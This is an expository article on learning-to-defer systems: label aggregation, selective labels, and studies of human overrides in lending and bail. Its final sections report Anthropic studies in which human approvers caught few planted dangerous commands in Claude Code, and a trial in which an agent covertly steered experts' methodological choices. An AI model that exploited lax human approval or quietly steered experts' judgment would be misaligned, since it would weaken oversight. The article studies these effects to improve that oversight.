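Training a separate model for each reviewer ignores what the reviewers have in common. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) proposes a single model that adapts to a new reviewer after seeing a few of that person's past decisions, much as a few permission decisions helped to predict a user's next one. But training such a model took many labels from many experts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reduce the number of labels needed by combining this approach with Hemmer and colleagues' idea. The combined model condenses a few of an expert's decisions into a numerical profile and uses it to predict where that expert will be right and to fill in the missing labels.

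One study simulated ten experts on three sets of images, with as few as 20 labels per expert. On one set of photographs, a deliberately weak classifier was right 76.3% of the time by itself and the experts about 82%. With 100 labels per expert, the combined system reached about 89% in a test that included five experts whose labels it had not trained on. A version that ignored differences between experts reached 85.8%, so most of the gain over the classifier alone came from having experts at all, and about three points came from knowing which expert was available.

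The lender's reviewers decide 100 files each, so the number of labels would be about right, but consistency is a problem. Each simulated expert was always right on eight of the ten kinds of image and always wrong on the other two, whereas real reviewers make occasional mistakes. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels in the small starting set can do disproportionate damage. When they made the simulated experts much weaker, always right on only two kinds of image, the combined system did 3.6 points worse than the classifier alone.

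### Choosing whom to ask

If labels are expensive, the lender can also buy only some of them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses which experts' answers to pay for when the correct answer to each training case is already known. The program starts with a large set of candidate routing rules and discards those that do badly as answers come in. For each case, it picks one expert at random and queries her with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules differ on whether to send her the case. If the rules all give the same result, her answer would change little, so the program usually doesn't pay for it.

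Requesting answers selectively would distort the data, so each answer gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being requested. If one of ten reviewers is picked at random and then has a 50% chance of being asked, the chance of requesting her answer is 5%, so it counts 20 times.

On ten standard datasets, the method matched the accuracy of asking every expert with less than 40% of the queries. Part of this reduction comes simply from asking at most one expert per case. The datasets with two classes had two experts, so this alone halved the queries, and the selective step reduced them further to 35–40%. With 26 experts for the 26 letters of the alphabet, asking one expert per case cuts the queries below 4% even without the selective step. All the experts were simulated, each perfect on one class and guessing on the rest, which makes it unusually easy to learn what each expert is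 good at.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system without a prepared training set. Cases arrive one at a time, the available reviewers change, and the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. To learn about the options it would otherwise not use, it sometimes picks a label or an available reviewer at random. The guaranteed gap between its average performance and that of the best fixed rule shrinks slowly, and halving it can take eight times as many cases. In lending or medicine, the random picks also mean knowingly giving some people's cases to a worse decision-maker.

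### Three votes on one file

So far a label was either missing or usable. Many labels are simply wrong, and the obvious remedy is to have several people decide the same file. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right whenever all three are, or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

This gains nearly ten points but triples the work, so reviewing all 1,000 deferred files would take 1,000 hours instead of 333.

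Shared errors reduce the gain from majority voting. Suppose three reviewers are each right in 80% of files, but a forged payslip fools all three in 10% of files and they err independently on the rest. The majority is then right in only 87% of files, and adding more reviewers could not raise that above 90%. If they share all their errors, the majority is right in 80% of files, and the second and third reviews add nothing. Reviewers who see the same machine recommendation and had the same training probably share many errors.

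A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best reviewer alone, because less accurate reviewers can outvote the best one. If one reviewer is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 82% of the time.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each reviewer's reliability and the correct answers together, without any ground truth. Let $z_{im}$ be reviewer $m$'s answer on file $i$, $\pi_k$ the share of files whose correct answer is $k$, and $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ how often reviewer $m$ answers $j$ when $k$ is correct. In the version set out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the program alternates between two calculations:

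$$p(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k), \qquad \theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im}=j} p(y_i = k)}{\sum_i p(y_i = k)}.$$

The left-hand formula estimates the correct answers from the reviewers' reliability, and the right-hand formula estimates their reliability from those answers. The program also updates $\pi_k$ each time.

In an invented example, reviewers A, B and C all decide the same 100 loan files. Half the files deserve a loan, and each reviewer is as accurate on those as on the rest, so a single accuracy figure describes each person. All three agree on 34 files. B disagrees with the other two on 24, C on another 24, and A on the remaining 18. The program starts by assuming the majority is always right. The upper rows give the chance that the majority's answer is correct.

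| | Files | Start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| B or C stands alone | 48 | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| A stands alone | 18 | 100% | 69% | 20% |
| Estimated accuracy of A | | 82% | 78% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy of B and of C | | 76% | 70% | 60% |

At the start, A agrees with the majority on 82 files, and B and C on 76 each. With these rates as accuracy estimates, the majority is only 69% likely to be right when A disagrees with both B and C. This lowers the estimates for B and C, which lowers the majority's probability again in the next round. After many rounds, the program rates A's answer as more likely to be right than the answer B and C share. This happens because A agrees with B on 58 files and with C on 58, but B and C agree with each other on only 52, barely more than chance would produce.

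This verdict rests on little evidence. If B and C had agreed on 56 files instead of 52, the program would have estimated A's accuracy at 73% and the others' at 67%, and it would have followed the majority when A disagreed with both. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about five in 100 files.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per product, and Dawid–Skene recovered the correct label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no voters were deliberately misleading. It rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when voters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, because the method, unlike a simple vote, can learn that imbalance. But the simulated voters erred independently, as the formula assumes. If B and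 C had trained together and shared a mistake, the program would treat their agreement as evidence of skill.

The lender can't run the method on its present records because only one reviewer decided each file. Having two more people decide 100 of the files would take about 67 hours. Using two reviewers per file would take less time but generally isn't enough, as Hanada and Futami explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026). Two reviewers give three frequencies (how often each grants, and how often both do), but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each person and the share of files that deserve a loan. Three reviewers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Two reviewers can be enough if the files fall into two groups with different shares of good applicants, such as low and high scores, and the reviewers' error rates are the same in both. Even then,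 the data fit equally well if "grant" and "decline" are swapped throughout, so someone has to assume that at least one reviewer is better than chance.

Trusted answers for a few files help with all of this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene with only two annotators, both language models, and initialized it with 400 human labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, also used a trusted subset, on which it held the answers fixed. Its in-house experts had no track record, so the program started each of them with the equivalent of 50 correct answers. A lender that gave a new reviewer the same starting credit would still estimate her accuracy at 92% after she got five of ten similar files wrong.

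More detailed versions need more data. *AGORA* (2026), on combining the ratings of language-model judges, points out that Dawid–Skene has $K(K-1)$ unknowns per judge for $K$ possible ratings. Each of the lender's ten reviewers would therefore have two unknowns when choosing between grant and decline, but 20 when using a five-point risk scale, for a total of 200. If the quality being rated is continuous, sorting it into classes also adds an error that more data won't remove.

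Another extension, GLAD, accounts for some files being harder than others. It sets the chance of a correct answer at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the reviewer's ability and $\beta$ is higher for easier files. A reviewer with $\alpha = 2$ is right 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 60% when it is 0.2. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, the chance is always above 50%, so GLAD can't describe a forged payslip that nearly every reviewer accepts as real. The formula for the doctors' overrides has the same limit.

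Consistent errors are easier to correct than random ones. If a reviewer always cuts loans by €2,000 too much, the lender can add €2,000 back. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a routing method for numerical predictions. The system learns how to correct each expert while it learns whom to consult, and it accounts for how poor an expert's corrected answers look until the correction is finished. On four test streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

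### How wrong labels move a threshold

Random slips do little harm to a model that only has to pick the likelier answer. They do much more to one that reports probabilities. Suppose the reviewers reach the wrong answer in 10% of files, whatever the file. If "grant" is correct for a share $p$ of similar files, the records will show "grant" for a share

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p.$$

| Correct share | 0% | 11% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
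|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the records | 10% | 19% | 50% | 70% | 86% |

A predicted probability of 50% is unchanged, so with enough data the model still puts each case on the right side of it. But every other probability moves towards 50%. If the payment company's system learned from such labels and kept its 75% threshold, it would send a purchase to a reviewer whenever its true chance of being right was below 81%. The effect is worse with a low threshold. Suppose the lender trained a default model on reviewers' opinions of who will default, with the same 10% of slips, and kept lending only to applicants with a predicted risk below 10%. Even a perfectly safe applicant would score 10%, so the lender would refuse everyone.

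More files of the same kind don't remove this bias. Taking the majority vote of three independent reviewers cuts the slip rate to 2.8%, which still turns a true 75% into 73.6%. Hanada and Futami warn that adjusting a model's probabilities to match such labels can make those probabilities less accurate. With a single reviewer's labels, a model that correctly gave 75% would then give 70%.

If the error rates are known, the lender can undo the distortion. Let $a$ be the chance that a reviewer grants a loan that she should decline, and $b$ the chance that she grants one that she should grant. The correct share is then

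$$\frac{\text{recorded share} - a}{b - a}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, the correction turns a recorded 70% back into 75%. The division also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of 1.25 here, or 5 if the reviewers are right only 60% of the time.

When $a$ and $1-b$ differ, even the 50% point moves. If cautious reviewers wrongly declined 20% of good files and wrongly granted only 2% of bad ones, a model trained on their decisions would recommend a loan only when the true chance that "grant" is correct exceeded 62%. The correction also assumes that reviewers err equally often on easy and borderline files, which is doubtful for a lender that defers only borderline ones.

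### When nobody is wrong

All these calculations assume that each file has one correct answer. That is sometimes true, as when the question is whether a payslip is forged, but two reviewers can agree on every fact in a file and still decide differently.

Suppose two reviewers both put a loan applicant's risk of default at 11%. One thinks a default costs the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, so she lends only below 10% and declines. The other thinks it costs seven times as much, so he lends below 12.5% and grants the loan. Neither has made a mistake, and the applicant's repayments won't settle which cut-off is right, because that depends on how much risk the lender wants.

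Merging the reviewers' decisions hides the difference between their cut-offs. If half the reviewers use each cut-off, files with an 11% risk get "grant" about half the time. A model could predict every one of these decisions if it were given the reviewer's identity, but without it, the model can't distinguish the split from noise or do better than 50% on these files.

Dawid–Skene can make matters worse by turning a divided staff into a confident answer. Suppose six of ten reviewers would grant a loan and four would decline it. If the method rates each reviewer as right 80% of the time and has no prior reason to favour either answer, it will give "grant" a 94% chance of being correct. Over many such files, it will also rate the stricter reviewers as unreliable and discount them on files where they noticed something the others missed. Weighting reviewers by capability has the same weakness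 if capability is estimated from agreement. Averaging reviewers' edits can also produce a decision that nobody chose. If half the reviewers would lend €12,000 and the other half nothing, the average is €6,000, which all of them might think pointless.

A lender can find out fairly easily why two reviewers disagreed. It can give one of them the same file again months later, with the applicant's name removed. If her answer changes, the first one may have been a slip. If it doesn't, she can discuss the file with the colleague who decided otherwise. Sometimes one of them knew something the other didn't, and they will agree once both know it. If they still differ, they probably disagree about the policy.

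Merging labels makes sense when reviewers disagree because of slips, or about a question of fact on which they had the same information. It loses information when they had different facts, applied different rules or wanted different things, or when the disagreement is itself useful, for instance as a sign that a file should go to a panel. In those cases the lender should keep every decision with the reviewer's name, and train the model to predict either each reviewer's decision separately or the share who would grant the loan. Hanada and Futami similarly distinguish their correction, which aims to recover one hidden true answer, from methods that model the spread of judgements. A model of the spread still can't determine the decision on a file where the staff split six to four, so someone with the authority has to choose a cut-off before the lender lets the model decide anything.

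## Unreviewed cases, unseen outcomes and biased overrides

To choose that cut-off sensibly, the lender would want to know how often people near it repay, but it has repayment records only for people who got a loan. Suppose the system granted 7,000 of the 9,000 applications it decided automatically and refused the other 2,000, while the reviewers granted half of the 1,000 deferred to them.

| Applications | Number | Reviewer's decision | Repayment |
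|---|---|---|---|
| Granted by the system | 7,000 | Missing | Known |
| Refused by the system | 2,000 | Missing | Missing |
| Granted by a reviewer | 500 | Known | Known |
| Refused by a reviewer | 500 | Known | Missing |

Only 500 files have both entries, and another year of applications would leave the same cells empty. Even those 500 files don't show what would have happened under a different decision. If a reviewer cuts a loan from €12,000 to €8,000 and the borrower repays it, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid €12,000.

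A lender can't test whether the people it refused would have repaid, but in a few medical settings developers can see how the treatments a doctor didn't choose would have worked. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used records of urinary tract infections, where a laboratory tests the bacteria against several antibiotics, including ones the doctor didn't prescribe. The results take days, so the doctor has to choose without them, but developers can use them later to evaluate each drug. The learned policies chose effective drugs more often than the clinicians did, while using fewer of the broad-spectrum antibiotics that doctors try to hold in reserve.

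### Selective labels

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem of missing outcomes in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have come back to court if released.

In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), $Y^*$ is the outcome that would follow a loan, with 1 for a default, and $Z$ is 1 if the lender pays the loan out and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded outcome is

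$$Y = Z\,Y^*.$$

A zero in the database can therefore mean either that the borrower repaid or that no loan was made. A model trained on $Y$ would rate the refused applicants as the safest.

Sometimes two people's choices determine what is observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or fails to pay. Loan applicants can likewise turn down the terms they are offered. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that both judges and applicants probably act on private information that the data don't fully capture.

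### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It works if cases reach judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix.

Suppose two of the lender's reviewers each decide 1,000 randomly assigned files. The lenient one grants 900 loans, and the strict one grants 600, of which 50 default. To test a model, the lender ranks the lenient reviewer's 900 borrowers by the model's risk estimate and removes the 300 riskiest. That leaves 600 loans, as many as the strict reviewer granted, and the lender knows all their outcomes. If 30 of them defaulted, the model did better than the strict reviewer at the same grant rate.

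The test can't show how the model would perform if it granted more than 900 loans. The lenient reviewer also improves the model's results somewhat by first rejecting 100 applicants, perhaps after phoning them. Finally, the lender has to assign files to reviewers at random. If it sends each file to the reviewer who is best at that type, as a good routing rule would, the two reviewers' files are no longer comparable.

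Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions, using the near-random assignment of judges among other strategies. In one policy simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They also considered whether judges might have other aims, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results are estimates of the effects of a policy that no court had adopted.

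A related method estimates the missing outcomes by extrapolation. Suppose reviewers who approve 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their loan applications have default rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% among their borrowers. If the trend continues, a reviewer who approved every application would have a default rate of 10%, or ten defaults per 100 applications. The reviewer who approves 90 of 100 applications has about eight defaults, so about two of the ten people she refused would have defaulted.

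*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this idea to evaluate overrides. It compares each judge's results with the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency, because a judge who overrides only to release more people should do as well as the algorithm at that higher rate. The results were similar with straight lines, more flexible curves, and a version that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and bounded the rest.

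*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that give common shortcuts for selective labels a firmer basis and estimate the main measures more efficiently. The team demonstrated the methods on real criminal justice data.

### Inverse propensity weighting

When each file's chance of review is known, the lender can weight each reviewed file by one divided by that chance, as DeSalvo and colleagues do with the expert answers they pay for. The file then also stands in for similar ones that nobody reviewed. Let $R_i$ be 1 if someone reviewed file $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $e(x_i)$ be the chance of review for a file with features $x_i$. The weighted form of the behaviour-cloning penalty is

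$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i}{e(x_i)}\,\ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i, m_i),\, d_i\big),$$

where $n$ now counts all applications. The same weights can correct for missing repayments, with the chance of getting a loan in place of the chance of review.

The method needs two assumptions. One, called overlap, is that every type of file has some real chance of review. The lender's rule breaks this assumption because it leaves no reviewed files outside the deferral band to weight, however many applications come in. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, argues that overlap is often an unreasonable assumption when experts do the selecting, for instance because some offenders are not eligible for bail.

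The "missing at random" assumption requires the recorded features to account for any link between selection and outcome. It fails when reviewers act on something they learn by phone and don't record. Suppose 400 self-employed applicants all have a recorded default risk of 11%. Reviewers call them and lend to the 100 who have signed contracts, of whom 5% default. The other 300 would have defaulted at a rate of 13%. Weighting each loan by 4 to represent all 400 applicants turns the 5 observed defaults into an estimated 20, but 44 would have defaulted if everyone had received a loan. A lender that relied on this estimate would start lending to applicants without contracts.

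If the lender doubts this assumption, it can report a range. Without any assumption, anywhere from 0 to 300 of the 300 refused applicants could have defaulted, so the overall default rate could be between 1% and 76%. If the lender assumes that the refused applicants are one to four times as risky as the borrowers, the range narrows to between 5% and 16%, which includes the true 11%. Similarly, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives a single answer under both assumptions and, for certain measures of loss, only a range when the decision-maker may have information that is not in the data.

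### Random audits

The surest way to get overlap is to send some automatic decisions to reviewers at random. If the lender does this with 2% of its 9,000 automatic decisions, it gets 180 extra files, which take 60 hours to review. Each extra file had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so it has a weight of 50, while the 1,000 deferred files keep a weight of 1.

Suppose the reviewers override four of the 180. The estimate for all 9,000 is then 200 overrides, twice as many as in the deferred files, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80 to 500. If they override none, there could still be up to about 150 among the 9,000. An audit this small can show that the routing rule misses many cases, but not precisely how many.

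The heavy weights also make training unstable, since a reviewer's random mistake on one audited file counts fifty times. By a common rule of thumb (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,180 files give about as much precision as 222 equally weighted ones. To learn more about the people it turned away, the lender could divide the same 60 hours unevenly, auditing 100 of the 2,000 automatic refusals, with a weight of 20, and 80 of the 7,000 automatic loans, with a weight of 87.5.

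An audit shows what a reviewer would have decided, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To learn that, the lender has to grant some loans it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 50 of these applicants, chosen at random, and 20% of them default. If each default loses €8,100 and each repaid loan earns €900, the experiment costs €45,000. A bank may find that cost acceptable, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, which is one reason so much of this research relies on differences between judges.

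### Cases on which experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead trust the experts where they are consistent. If nearly every reviewer refuses applicants who are in insolvency proceedings, the lender can label those applicants as defaults, although it never lent to them. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this approach assumes that a consistent rejection implies a bad outcome. It supplies labels for the cases that experts always reject, where weighting fails because there are no observed outcomes.

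*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops the idea into "label amalgamation", which combines the experts' decisions with the observed outcomes. In simulations with selective labels, it predicted better than the alternatives in every set-up except the one known to make it fail. The simulations also varied how far the experts shared a bias, which is the obvious danger in practice. If all ten of the lender's reviewers distrusted freelancers, the method would label every freelancer they refused as a default, and there would be no repayment records to contradict those labels. Giving loans to a small random sample of the refused applicants could reveal the error.

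### Learning a policy that complements the reviewers

Methods for learning to defer usually need the right answer for every training case. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that instead learns from past human actions and the reward from each, such as the interest rate a lender offered and the resulting profit. It trains a model to choose actions together with a router that assigns each case to the model or to a person. Training the two together means the model can specialise in the cases that people handle badly.

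A simple form of the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\left[s_i + (1-s_i)\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\right].$$

Here $a_i$ is the action the person took, $r_i$ is the reward, and $s_i$ is 1 if the router would leave the case to a person. The fraction divides how often the new model would take that action by how often people took it in similar cases. Suppose reviewers offered four-fifths of some group 8% interest, earning €100 per loan, and the rest 12%, earning €140, for an average of €108. The estimate for a model that always offers 12% uses only the loans made at 12%, each with a weight of 5, and comes to €140, so the router would give this group to the model.

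If the reviewers had always offered 8%, the data would contain no outcomes for 12%. Gao and colleagues address this with a variant that treats consistent choices as a sign of expertise. Another variant detects cases unlike any in the records and sends them to a person, who is more likely to handle a new kind of case well. In tests with real and synthetic human decisions, the combined system did better than either people or the model alone.

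The €140 estimate again depends on the assumption that the records explain the reviewers' choices. If reviewers offered 12% only to applicants who mentioned on the phone that no other bank would lend to them, the €140 is a poor guide to what other applicants would have accepted. Access to such private information is the best reason to keep a reviewer, but it also makes this estimate unreliable.

### What deferral itself changes

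A lender that introduces human review and then sees better results can't be sure that the review caused them, since the applicants may have changed too. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential results, $T_i(1)$ if a person decides it and $T_i(0)$ if the machine does, and the effect of deferral on that case is

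$$\tau_i = T_i(1) - T_i(0).$$

If the system stores the machine's answer on deferred cases and the correct answer is known, the effect of deferral on each case is the person's score minus the machine's, where a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. When the person approves the machine's answer, the effect is zero. If repayment determines the correct answer, the effect on the translator's file is −1. If 60 of the lender's 100 overrides were corrections and 40 were mistakes, deferral improved accuracy on the 1,000 files by two percentage points.

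Selective labels also limit how well a lender can check its reviewers' overrides. When a reviewer turns a refusal into a loan, the lender can later see whether the borrower repays, but it can't check an override that turns a loan into a refusal, because there is no repayment to observe.

Palomba and colleagues' other method applies when the machine's answers on deferred cases are missing, as when a hospital hands some patients over to a model. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of the routing threshold. These should be nearly identical apart from who decided them. The lender could use profit as the outcome, because a refused loan is known to earn nothing even without a repayment record. At a default risk of 7%, an automatic loan earns €270 on average. If applications just above 7%, which go to reviewers, earn €310, then review adds €40 per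 application at that point and costs €20.

This estimate holds only at the threshold, so it doesn't measure the effect of review at a risk of 10%. It also assumes that, without review, average results would change smoothly across the threshold. That assumption fails if sales staff adjust an applicant's income to keep the score under 7% and avoid a review. Both methods also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result of another, which is doubtful when a long queue makes reviewers hurry. Palomba and colleagues tested their approach on seven deferring systems, using one synthetic and four real datasets.

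### When overrides help and when they harm

In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found evidence that staff at a child-abuse hotline can correct a machine's errors by overriding it. The staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a tool that scores each report's risk, and a technical fault had made it display wrong scores for some reports. They followed the tool's advice less often when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval, presumably because the call and the family's records didn't match the score.

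The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US, did much worse. For 90% of them, misconduct was higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

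The good and bad judges had similar demographics and experience, though the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the bad ones to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

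Angelova and colleagues summarise mixed evidence from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

Overrides can treat groups of people differently, as they did in Kentucky. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges often ignored the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. Judges were probably cautious because a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, a reason that McKay (2025) gives in *Who decides?* and that also applies to lenders.

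*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. An earlier draft reports that, among defendants with low or moderate scores, lenient bail became more common by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If the judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because of their higher scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

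The 2025 version leaves this comparison out of its abstract and conclusion, so it should carry less weight than the main result. A gap between people with the same score also doesn't by itself prove bias, because the judges may have known something relevant that the score left out. To settle that, researchers need to estimate how often the people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate average misconduct risk by race. It attributes two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the release decisions. Ashesh Rambachan separately estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News'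 *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### What a learned reviewer inherits

A learned reviewer can treat groups more unequally than the human reviewers did. Suppose reviewers refuse 40% of applicants from one district and 60% of applicants with the same finances from another. A model that always picks the more likely verdict will refuse nobody from the first district and everybody from the second. Removing the district from the data may not help if the model can infer it from an employer or a bank branch. Override recall doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures how many overrides the model reproduces, regardless of whether they corrected errors or reflected prejudice.

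Good overrides are harder for a model to learn. Angelova and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict judges' release decisions from the information that both the judges and the original algorithm had. The bad judges did worse than this model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists did worse than the models of theirs. The good judges did better than the model because their advantage came from information it didn't have. The child-protection overrides would pose a similar difficulty. If a model's only input were the faulty score, the overrides would look arbitrary. With the family's records as well, it might learn to detect when the score conflicted with them, but it would also need to stop overriding once engineers had repaired the tool.

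Training only on reviewers whose overrides turn out well was feasible for whole groups of judges, but each of the lender's reviewers has about ten overrides, which is too few to judge her by. If five of these turned refusals into loans, and each borrower had an 11% risk of default, there is a 56% chance that all five would repay even if the reviewer had picked them at random. The lender has no outcomes for her other five overrides, which turned loans into refusals. To get any, it would have to pay out a small random sample of the loans she wanted to refuse.

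## Habitual approval and automated reviewers

Granting a sample of the loans that a reviewer wanted to refuse would test whether her judgement is good, but not whether she reached it independently of the system. She usually decides after seeing the system's recommendation, often after hundreds of similar ones that seemed fine. If she accepts a recommendation out of habit, her approval still enters the next system's training data as an expert's opinion.

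### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code long asked users for permission before it ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether users read the requests.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The published totals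 imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers' refusals with the classifier's would have raised the share of commands caught from the classifier's 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

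Testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who click quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request. Fatigue is still the obvious explanation for the drop.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. It also published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the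 default. These weaknesses probably aren't enough to reverse the gap, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for developers working on their own code.

Records from real use support this. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

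For a learned reviewer, the important question is how far an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous. If people catch a share $c$ of dangerous commands and approve 97% of harmless ones, each approval multiplies the odds of danger by

$$\frac{1-c}{0.97}.$$

Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. If reviewers catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did, an approved command still has about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. If they caught 90%, the chance would fall to 0.1%. A behaviour clone trained on the testers' clicks would probably learn to approve everything, and it would still agree with them about 97% of the time.

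### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The planted commands were plainly bad, but reviewers also decide many questions that have no single right answer, where a system's influence is harder to notice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

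They asked 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect to spend about an hour working with Claude Code. The task was to judge whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend expanding or ending it. On the way, each analyst had to make four choices about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
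|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating cost |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences in the farms' levels | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to include | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

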